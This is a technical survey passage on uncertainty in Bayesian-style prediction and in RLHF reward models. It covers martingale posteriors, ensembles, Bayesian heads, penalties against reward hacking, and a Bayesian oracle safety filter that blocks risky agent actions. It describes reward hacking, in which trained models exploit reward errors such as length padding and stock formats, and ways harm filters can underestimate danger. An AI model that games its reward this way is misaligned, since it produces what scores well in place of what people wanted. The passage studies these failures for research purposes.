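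Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer the same question many times in a row, and they recorded the exact probability of each option at every step. For Llama 3.1, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Adding a few independently sampled answers to the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

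Less drift sometimes came with worse calibration. On a set of common-sense questions, adding five sampled answers raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, which matched asking directly, but calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Adding fine-tuning as well reduced the error to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration. The stabilisation is ambiguous, because a model that only copied the pattern of its earlier answers would stabilise too.

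### From predictions back to parameters

In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) use the martingale property, which is also useful for testing, to recover uncertainty about a parameter from predictions alone. They start from the idea that we are uncertain about a parameter because we haven't seen all the data. With infinitely many readings we could calculate it, so they simulate the missing readings.

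1. Draw the next reading from the current prediction.
2. Add it to the data and update the prediction.
3. Continue until the quantity of interest, such as the average reading, settles.
4. Go back to the real data and repeat many times. The distribution of the settled values is the martingale posterior.

In the running example after one reading of 1, the first simulated reading moves the posterior mean by a random amount with variance $\tfrac16$. The second adds variance $\tfrac1{12}$, the third adds $\tfrac1{20}$, and the total approaches $\tfrac12$. The long-run averages therefore have distribution $N(0.5, 0.5)$, the exact posterior. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that simulating readings this way recovers the posterior for Bayesian models in general, under mild conditions.

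Suppose another method makes the same first prediction, $N(0.5, 1.5)$, but never updates it. Its simulated readings always average 0.5 in the long run, so its martingale posterior has no width.

Fong and colleagues also apply the procedure to predictors that don't come from a prior and a likelihood. The martingale property, which is weaker than exchangeability, is enough to make the predictions converge. Some martingale posteriors therefore don't correspond to any ordinary Bayesian model of the data, and the order of the simulated readings can affect the result. By the standards discussed earlier, they generalise Bayesian inference, much as replacing the likelihood with a loss does.

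A prior-fitted network is a natural starting point because its output for a single case mixes both kinds of uncertainty. *TabMGP* (2025) draws the simulated data from TabPFN itself. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid this because Falck and colleagues had found that transformers violate the martingale property, and because rerunning the network after every simulated reading takes too much computation. They use only the network's first prediction and apply a simple update formula that satisfies the property by design. The calculation takes seconds, and they report well-calibrated intervals for averages and medians in simulations.

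But in the formula, how fast the predictions settle depends only on the number of rows and input columns in the data set. Two new cases with the same predictive distribution therefore get the same epistemic uncertainty, even if one lies among thousands of similar rows and the other is far from all of them. Simulating from the network itself could distinguish these cases, provided that the network responds to added data nearly as a Bayesian model would.

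## Uncertainty estimates in reward models

Developers train language models to produce responses that people prefer. People can't judge every response during training, so a second network, the reward model, scores them. It is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The language model learns from these scores even when they are wrong, so many researchers want reward models to output an uncertainty as well.

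### From comparisons to rewards

The training data are comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns rewards into the probability of each choice:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The likelihood of an annotator's choice between two responses is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the reward of the preferred response and $r^-$ is the reward of the other. Equal rewards give each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.88. Ordinary training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$.

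Developers then generate new responses, score them, and use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring ones more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward often keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. Selection alone causes part of it. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by about 1.8 on average. Training also shifts the language model towards responses unlike those the annotators compared, where errors are more likely.

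Not every reward model error does damage. A common training method raises the probability of a response if its reward is above its group's average and lowers it otherwise. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the reward model overrates the third response by 1, the average rises to 0.75 and the third response now exceeds it, so training reinforces a response it should have suppressed. Overrating the first response by 1 instead wouldn't change the direction of any update.

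### What each estimate treats as unknown

The estimates in use differ mainly in which part of the network they allow to vary.

| Estimate | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of separately pretrained models | All weights, including the pretraining run | Architecture and training data |
| Ensemble fine-tuned from one model | The fine-tuning of all weights | The pretrained starting point |
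| Ensemble of adapters | Small corrections to the layers, and the last layer | The original weights |
| Ensemble of heads | The layers after the features | The features |
| Dropout before the last layer | Which features are switched off | All trained weights |
| Bayesian linear head | The weights of one linear layer | The features |
| Predicted variance | Noise in the reward itself | All trained weights |

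*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such estimates, points out that the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for randomness in the annotator's choice. The reward is then a fixed but unknown number, and all uncertainty about it is epistemic. A predicted variance changes this model by making the reward itself random, which moves the choice probabilities closer to 0.5. If two rewards differ by 2 on average and each has a noise variance of 2, the better response is chosen with probability 0.77. A difference of about 1.2 without noise gives the same probability, so labels for one pair of responses can't distinguish the two explanations. The predicted variance also doesn't measure how little data the model has seen, for the same reasons as with other variance heads.

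Whether ensemble members start from different pretrained models matters a great deal. Gleave and Irving (2022) found an early sign of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model to judge summaries of Reddit posts, giving each member its own random last layer and a random half of the comparisons. In one experiment, they selected 4,096 comparisons for training, each time taking the one with the most disagreement between members out of 16 random candidates. This worked no better than choosing at random.

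To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as the annotator, so that they knew the true choice probabilities. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was only weakly related to the ensemble's error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for 3 members and at most 0.36 for 42. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so a calibration test would not have revealed the problem. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, and they tested only summarisation.

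In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the standard deviation in accuracy among reward models of the same size was below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time, at every size. Models from the same run agreed more often, but when one overestimated its highest-scoring response, the others tended to overestimate it too.

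So much of the uncertainty lies in the pretraining run, which most of the estimates in the table hold fixed. Even models from separate pretraining runs can share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which every member of an ensemble gave a high reward to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

### Rewards that differ by a constant

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any probabilities, so the data can't determine that constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

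Suppose one ensemble member gives two responses rewards of 1 and −1, and another gives them 6 and 4. Both give the first response a 0.88 probability of being preferred, so comparing their preferences wouldn't distinguish them. Yet the standard deviation across members is 3.5 for each response. Intervals of two standard deviations around the average rewards would overlap heavily, so the ensemble would appear to have no information about which response is better, even though its members agree completely.

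Constant offsets between ensemble members also hide real disagreement. Suppose the members' rewards for one response have a standard deviation of 1, and their rewards for another are identical. Adding independent offsets with a standard deviation of 3.5 raises these figures to 3.6 and 3.5, so a penalty on uncertainty would treat the two responses almost alike. Taking the lowest reward in the ensemble also fails, because it usually comes from the member with the lowest offset.

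The usual remedy is a centring penalty, which Eisenstein and colleagues use and *RewardUQ* writes as an addition to the training loss:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(r^+ + r^-\big)^2.$$

The member with rewards of 6 and 4 has a penalty of $100\gamma$ on that pair. Subtracting 5 from both rewards removes the penalty without changing the choice probability, so training moves both members to 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, though its own hyperparameter search selected $\gamma = 0$ for three of ten base models. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so on a new prompt the members' constants agree only as far as the centring generalises. Computing the spread of the difference between two responses' rewards avoids the problem, because the constants cancel.

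In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) show how much raw rewards can vary across an ensemble. They trained a reward model with 2 billion weights, froze everything before the last layer, and trained ten linear heads on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons, without a centring penalty. On each of four benchmark sets, the median variance of a preferred response's reward across the ten heads was above 3.81. The differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across heads, so constant offsets between heads can't explain all of the variance.

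The heads may still have agreed about which response was better. Two heads with differences of 2 and 4 make the same choice, but the variance of their differences is 2. Some of the spread may also be left over from the random starting weights. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which lets each weight move by roughly 0.02 at most, about the size of a typical starting weight.

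### The Bayesian linear head

Of the estimates in the table, the Bayesian linear head has the most explicit derivation. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of features $z$, and the reward is $\theta^\top z$, with a prior $N(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$ on the weights $\theta$. The Laplace approximation then gives a normal posterior whose inverse covariance is the curvature

$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p(1-p)\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

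where $p$ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. Each comparison adds information only along the direction in which its two responses differ. It adds most when $p$ is near 0.5, because a choice that the model already predicts with near certainty says little about $\theta$. The standard deviation of a reward is

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Computing a reward model's uncertainty from a last-layer posterior takes one forward pass and one matrix product. The uncertainty shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate, but it is conditional on the features.

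Among other departures from the derivation, the version in *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. This follows earlier work on choosing comparisons one at a time, where recomputing the factor after every update would be slow. With a fixed data set, computing it would take only one extra pass after training. Since $p(1-p)$ is never above 0.25, leaving it out gives every comparison at least four times the weight it has in the derivation. The reward interval is then $\theta^\top z \pm \beta u$, with $\beta = 0.5$ for this method and $\beta = 2$ for the ensemble of heads and for dropout.

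For example, a reward model might have a single feature, a prior variance of 1, and 99 comparisons whose responses differ by 1 in that feature, with $p = 0.7$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is then 0.21, and the correct curvature is $99 \times 0.21 + 1 = 21.8$, which gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.21. Without the factor, the curvature is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Half of that standard deviation gives an interval of ±0.05, which contains only 18% of the probability under the Laplace posterior.

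The published formulas also use two different priors. The loss that determines the centre of the posterior averages over the $n$ comparisons before adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which corresponds to a prior precision of $n\lambda$. The curvature uses a prior precision of $\lambda$. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda = 0.01$, the two precisions are 620 and 0.01.

Another difficulty makes the intervals too wide. Suppose one feature equals 1 for every response. It cancels in $z^+ - z^-$, so the comparisons don't constrain its weight, whose variance stays at $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this adds 100 to the variance of every reward. The posterior is right, because comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, but $u$ is then useless for comparing responses. The standard deviation of a difference, which uses $z - z'$ instead of $z$, doesn't have this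 problem. The small $\beta$ may partly compensate for this shared component, but a single factor can't correct widths that are too small in some directions and too large in others.

### Well-covered features that mislead

Even a correctly computed Laplace posterior can give low uncertainty to the responses that exploit the reward model. Length is the standard example, because annotators often prefer longer answers and a reward model can learn to reward length for its own sake.

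Suppose one feature is length in hundreds of words. In 9,999 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of length, and annotators prefer the longer one 70% of the time. The fitted weight is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Padding an answer with 500 extra words therefore adds 4.2 to its reward, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Suppose another feature marks a rare quality that differed in only nine comparisons. With $p = 0.5$, its weight has a standard deviation of 0.55. A penalty on uncertainty would barely reduce the reward for padding, but it would discourage the rare quality.

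The cause of the error depends on why the annotators preferred longer answers. Perhaps they did so because longer answers were also more complete. If the network has separate features for length and completeness, and the two always differed together in the data, the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. The reward for a long but incomplete answer then keeps about half of its prior variance, and the method correctly flags the answer as uncertain. If the network has merged length and completeness into one feature, the method can't distinguish a long but incomplete answer from a complete one, and gives it a low uncertainty. A distribution over more of the network might give it a higher uncertainty.

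Or perhaps the annotators were in a hurry and did prefer longer responses. Then the posterior correctly describes what annotators choose, and more exact inference won't help, because the labels differ from what the developer wanted. Uncertainty about the reward function given those labels doesn't include that difference.

Ono and colleagues also treat only the linear head as uncertain, but they don't use the training comparisons. They measure how far the head's weights would have to move, in any direction, before a response's reward crossed its group's average. This measure avoids giving well-covered features special trust, but it also gives none to features that deserve it. A response whose reward is far above the average for its features counts as safe even if the reward is wrong.

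### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

A different prior can reduce the effect of length directly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the reward as $\theta^\top\Phi$. Here, unlike above, $\theta$ is a list of 1,024 factors for one response, and $\Phi$ holds one weight per factor, shared by all responses. All these numbers are non-negative, and gamma priors favour small values, so few factors matter for any response and misleading factors can end up with a weight near zero. They fit approximate posteriors for $\theta$ and $\Phi$ by variational inference, and intend the distribution over $\theta$ to represent ambiguity in preferences and the one over $\Phi$ to represent epistemic uncertainty.

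As in an ordinary reward model, training finds a single value for each weight of the language model that computes the factors, not a distribution over the weights.

With 40,000 training comparisons and a language model of 2 billion weights, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 74.2%, while an ensemble reached 69.9%. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from chat, safety and reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.5%. On comparisons in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

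It is less clear how much of this is Bayesian inference. The prior for $\theta$ is the same for every response, whatever its text. Exact inference in the model as written would therefore give both responses in any new comparison the same distribution over rewards, and predict every choice with probability one half. The useful predictions come from the trained network that maps text to factors, which Duan and colleagues describe as part of the inference rather than the model.

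The training objective also multiplies the KL divergences from the priors by 0.00001. This is reasonable for $\Phi$, because the published algorithm averages the likelihood term over comparisons, and with 40,000 of them the variational objective would use a multiplier of $1/40{,}000 = 0.000025$. But each response has its own $\theta$, whose divergence should count in full, so for $\theta$ the multiplier is too small by several orders of magnitude. As with evidential networks, the loss on the labels favours a distribution with no spread, and only the divergence term counteracts this. The multiplier therefore largely determines how uncertain the factors look, and Duan and colleagues chose it for accuracy.

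The treatment of $\Phi$ most deserves to be called Bayesian, conditional on everything the network has learned. The main experiments measure accuracy and robustness. They support the idea that the sparse, non-negative structure makes reward models less sensitive to length, but they provide little evidence about its uncertainty estimates because they don't check whether the spread of the reward predicts its errors.

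### The RewardUQ comparison

Most work on uncertain reward models adopts one method and measures the language model trained with it. *RewardUQ* instead compares the estimates themselves. It tests four of them:

- 20 small heads with two layers each, on fixed features
- 8 low-rank adapters
- dropout with 20 masks, in a language model trained directly on preferences, where the log of the ratio between a response's new and original probability serves as its reward
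- the Bayesian linear head

The base models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout take more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion weights. They tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, a set of 62,000 comparisons, and repeated the training on two other sets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. All final tests used RewardBench.

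A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. If $W$ is the share of correct predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the shares that are confident and correct or confident and wrong, it is

$$\frac{C_T}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-W) + 0.2W}.$$

No method was consistently best on this score. The Bayesian head came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which can't change the features, did much better on Skywork models than on general ones. On general models, adapters and dropout did better. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. It concludes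 that most earlier work, which started from general language models, could have done better with a base model already trained on preferences.

That advice is sound for accuracy but has a drawback for uncertainty, because the head's posterior takes the features learned from those 26 million comparisons as given.

The score also favours confidence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of those and about 4 of its 20 errors. Its intervals are informative, and it scores 0.37. The same model with zero-width intervals is confident about everything, including its errors, and scores 0.40. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score trades accuracy against the quality of the uncertainty, and filters out badly calibrated settings before ranking. But its calibration measure for intervals counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds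 of 0 and 1 for every comparison get a perfect result, as do zero-width bounds around calibrated probabilities.

The study doesn't test whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as comparisons accumulate, and I see reason to doubt that it does for the ensemble of heads. The ensemble's loss pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, much like Osband and colleagues' pull towards a prior draw. But the loss averages over the comparisons while the pull keeps a fixed strength, which causes the same problem as dropout with a fixed penalty. In the running example, an equally strong pull gives a variance of 0.25 after either one reading or a million.

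*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning so that the many other influences in that training don't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its tests therefore use responses that others collected rather than the unusual ones that training against a reward model tends to produce.

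## Acting on uncertain rewards and warnings of harm

A developer who has a reward model's uncertainty estimate still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose one of the methods just described gives a response the reward distribution $N(2,1)$. The training algorithm needs a single number for that response, and there are reasonable arguments for using 1, 2 or 3. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives both 1 and 3 from the same training objective.

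### Three scores from one distribution

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for changing the language model too much:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the version it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best $\pi$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, let $\beta = 0.5$.

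The simplest score is the expected reward, 2. The objective is linear in $r$, so averaging it over the reward distribution replaces $r$ with its mean, and the variance has no effect.

The score of 3 comes from an approach known as control as inference, which treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response succeeds and then conditions on success, with $\pi_0$ as the prior over responses. When $r$ is uncertain, the probability of success is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Converting that average back into a reward gives

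$$r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where the last step holds for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Uncertainty raises the score because success is evidence that the reward was high. Conditioning on it moves the belief about $r$ from $N(2,1)$ to $N(4,1)$. (With a normal distribution $e^{r/\beta}$ can exceed 1, so it isn't literally a probability, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.)

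The score of 1 is a robust one. It imagines an adversary who replaces the reward distribution $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between them:

$$r_{\text{rob}} = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The adversary's best distribution is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. If $p$ is normal, this only shifts the mean. Moving the mean from 2 to $m$ adds a penalty of $0.5 \times (2-m)^2/2$, so the adversary minimises $m + (2-m)^2/4$. The minimum is at $m = 0$, where the total is 1.

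The choice between these scores can reverse a decision. Suppose we are choosing between the uncertain response and a safer one whose reward is $N(1.5, 0.1)$, and $\pi_0$ gives both the same probability.

| Score | Uncertain response | Safer response | Probability ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 2 | 1.5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Control as inference | 3 | 1.6 | 16 to 1 |
| Robust | 1 | 1.4 | 0.45 to 1 |

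### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Developers who train several reward models usually combine their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of the robust score, if each member's score counts as an equally probable value of the reward. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the robust score is the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score. The variance penalty comes from expanding the logarithm:

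$$r_{\text{rob}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures the asymmetry of the distribution. Stopping after two terms gives the average minus $1/2\beta$ times the variance. This is exact for a normal distribution, whose further terms are all zero.

Ensemble scores can be far from normally distributed. Suppose four members score a response 3 and one scores it −2, so the average is 2 and the sample variance is 5.

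| $\beta$ | Robust score | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| Approaching 0 | −2 | No lower limit |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the variance penalty pushes the score below that of every member, which no distribution over these five scores could justify.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the two-term version for small ensembles because the further terms are hard to estimate, but the variance is hard to estimate too. With $K$ independent members and normally distributed scores, the relative error of the variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five members. For the response with distribution $N(2,1)$, an error of this size gives a score of 0.29 or 1.71 instead of 1. With five members, about one estimate in ten is below 27% of the true variance, and training favours the responses whose penalties are too small.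 Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 201 members.

### Where Bayes' rule stops

If an uncertainty method deserves to be called Bayesian, its distribution over rewards comes from Bayes' rule. A developer who wants the most reward on average should then use the mean of that distribution. Subtracting anything from the mean is caution, which can have two sources.

One is risk aversion. The robust score of 1 is the certain reward that a person with utility $-e^{-r/\beta}$ would value as much as the uncertain one. Choosing the response with the highest robust score is therefore also a Bayesian decision, and can be admissible in the sense defined at the start, but the caution comes from the utility function. The control-as-inference score uses Bayes' rule throughout, but it favors risk because of the assumption that success has probability $e^{r/\beta}$, which no preference data support.

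The other source is distrust of the distribution. An exact posterior wouldn't need a penalty to stop selection from inflating rewards. Suppose that 16 responses have true rewards drawn from $N(0,1)$ and each gets one score with noise of variance 1. The highest score is about 2.5 on average. The posterior mean for that response is half its score, or about 1.25 on average, and its true reward has the same average because the posterior mean conditions on all the data that determined the selection. So if training on the posterior mean produces responses whose true rewards are systematically lower than predicted, the prior, the likelihood or the approximation is wrong. A penalty is then an attempt to correct a faulty distribution using that distribution's own spread, and only experiments can show how well this works.

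### Experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed to know the true reward, so they replaced human annotators with a reward model with 7 billion weights. This model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the resulting labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million weights. The models in each ensemble used the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

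In one set of tests, software picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised the true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The true reward never declined as the number of responses grew if the ensemble used a cautious score, either its lowest member's score or one with a variance penalty. With plain averaging, it declined only when the labels were noisy. Since averaging did about as well as the cautious scores on clean labels, much of the gain there came from a better estimate rather than from caution.

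Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious scores reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$. A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, which noticeably reduced the final reward. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the average score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty whose multiplier was 0.1. Hahami and colleagues' formula would give a multiplier of $1/(2 \times 0.01) = 50$, which is 500 times as large, though they say that the adversary's $\beta$ need not equal the one in the training objective and that they tie the two for simplicity. The experiments support penalising variance, but not a multiplier of 50.

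Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They built ensembles of five from the reward models described earlier, whose members were pretrained either separately or in a single shared run, and applied them to assistant dialogue and two kinds of summary. They judged the results with a larger reward model, which was 79.5% accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, while the largest ensemble members averaged 71.4%. The larger model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles and might share their errors, so they also used a language model that hadn't seen that data as a judge.

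Ensembles of reward models beat single ones, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised best. Taking the lowest score was worse than using the average, the median or the average minus one standard deviation. But reward hacking continued. Summaries became too short when rewarded for consistency with the source and too long when rewarded for general quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats. The members of each ensemble shared these biases. If all five members give a score of 3 to a response whose true reward is 0, the variance is zero, so every rule for combining the scores returns 3 whatever the value of $\beta$.

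Banerjee and colleagues instead use variance to strengthen the KL penalty for responses with uncertain rewards. In their simulation with three possible responses, this reduced the chance of ending up with a model worse than the original from 39% to 0.15%. The simulation gave the algorithm the correct variances and made the errors independent, which is the most favourable case. For each combination of language model and reward source, they also ran training 80 times with this penalty and 80 times without it. The results varied less from run to run with the penalty, but that doesn't mean they were better.

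### Penalising responses for being unusual

Errors that all members of an ensemble share may still occur mostly on unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual responses directly. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This error should be large for responses unlike those the network was trained on.

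To test this, they had a language model with 3 billion weights generate 512 answers to each question, then selected the answer with the highest score. The small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
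| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from, so the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer regardless of reward worked best. This suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there, and that the penalty helped by weakening its influence.

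The penalty isn't a posterior variance, because the small network is never trained on preference labels or correct answers. Its error therefore can't measure the uncertainty those labels leave. Training it on more unlabelled responses of a certain kind would reduce the penalty on that kind, even if the reward model were wrong about it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that responses which exploit a reward model were outliers in its compressed internal representation. They penalise a response's distance from typical responses, scaled by how much typical responses vary in each direction, and prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that representation. Both methods depend on exploits being unusual, so they might miss a stock answer format that the original language model already used often.

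Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides instead of subtracting. An action's estimated value is divided by 1 plus a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across five value estimates and one across three simulated annotators. In a ten-by-ten grid where three trap squares paid misleading rewards, the agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard agent, a reduction of 93.6%. (A second comparison on a grid of the same size gives 10 visits against 141.)

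The cautious agent's average reward was only 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard agent. Singha considers this intended, because most of the standard agent's reward came from traps. But reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, so the low average suggests that the cautious agent seldom got there. The formula can also favor the worse action when values are negative. If an action is worth −4 and its uncertainty makes the divisor 2, its score is −2, which beats a certain −3. The proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume positive values. Singha also assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by an increasing function of the uncertainty, but the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every ensemble member violate this assumption.

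### A bound on the probability of harm

Some safety proposals depend on the posterior itself, not just on a score that correlates with error. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a safety filter could guarantee if it had an exact posterior. The filter examines each action that an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might exceed a threshold. It uses a list of theories that each assign probabilities to the observed data and to harm from any action. The list can be infinite but must be countable, and it must include the true theory with positive prior probability. Someone also has to specify what counts as harm, although the specification may mean different things under different theories.

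Averaging over theories can hide a warning. Suppose that three theories remain, and the threshold is 5%.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0087. A filter that uses this probability allows the action, even though the action causes harm 60% of the time if C is true.

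When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the following rule eventually gives a safe bound on the probability of harm. The filter finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, here C, and uses that theory's probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the largest posterior weight, so any other theory can match or beat its product only by predicting a higher probability of harm. The filter's figure is therefore at least as high as the true one. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

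An agent's observations are rarely independent because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues bound how far the true theory's posterior weight can fall. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of that weight never increases on average, so Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever rises far above its starting value. As a result, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, however long the agent runs.

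The filter therefore only has to keep every theory with enough weight. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If

$$\alpha < \delta \times p(\text{true theory}),$$

where $p$ is the prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest probability of harm among them is then a valid bound at every step. In the table, $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps A and B, which gives a bound of 0.02 and allows the action. With $\alpha = 0.005$ the filter also keeps C and blocks the action.

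The prior weight of the true theory determines how cautious the filter has to be. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha = 0.005$ is small enough only if that weight is above 0.1. Suppose the prior gives a weight of $2^{-k}$ to a theory that takes $k$ bits to describe. If the true theory takes 100 bits, $\alpha$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. The filter would keep many far-fetched theories, and an action would have to look safe under all of them. Nobody knows the right value of $\alpha$, because that would require knowing which theory is true.

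Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a small problem with an exact posterior. An agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on ten hidden binary digits, and a reward above a certain level counted as harm and ended the episode. With a small $\alpha$, the filter blocked almost everything, so there was little harm and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, harm was frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the posterior predictive. The 1,024 possible settings of the digits were equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. At large values of $\alpha$, the bound still held more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. For actions with a 50% probability of harm, the filter usually underestimated the danger.

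The choice of threshold also matters. At a threshold of 10%, even a filter using the true probabilities allowed frequent harm, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

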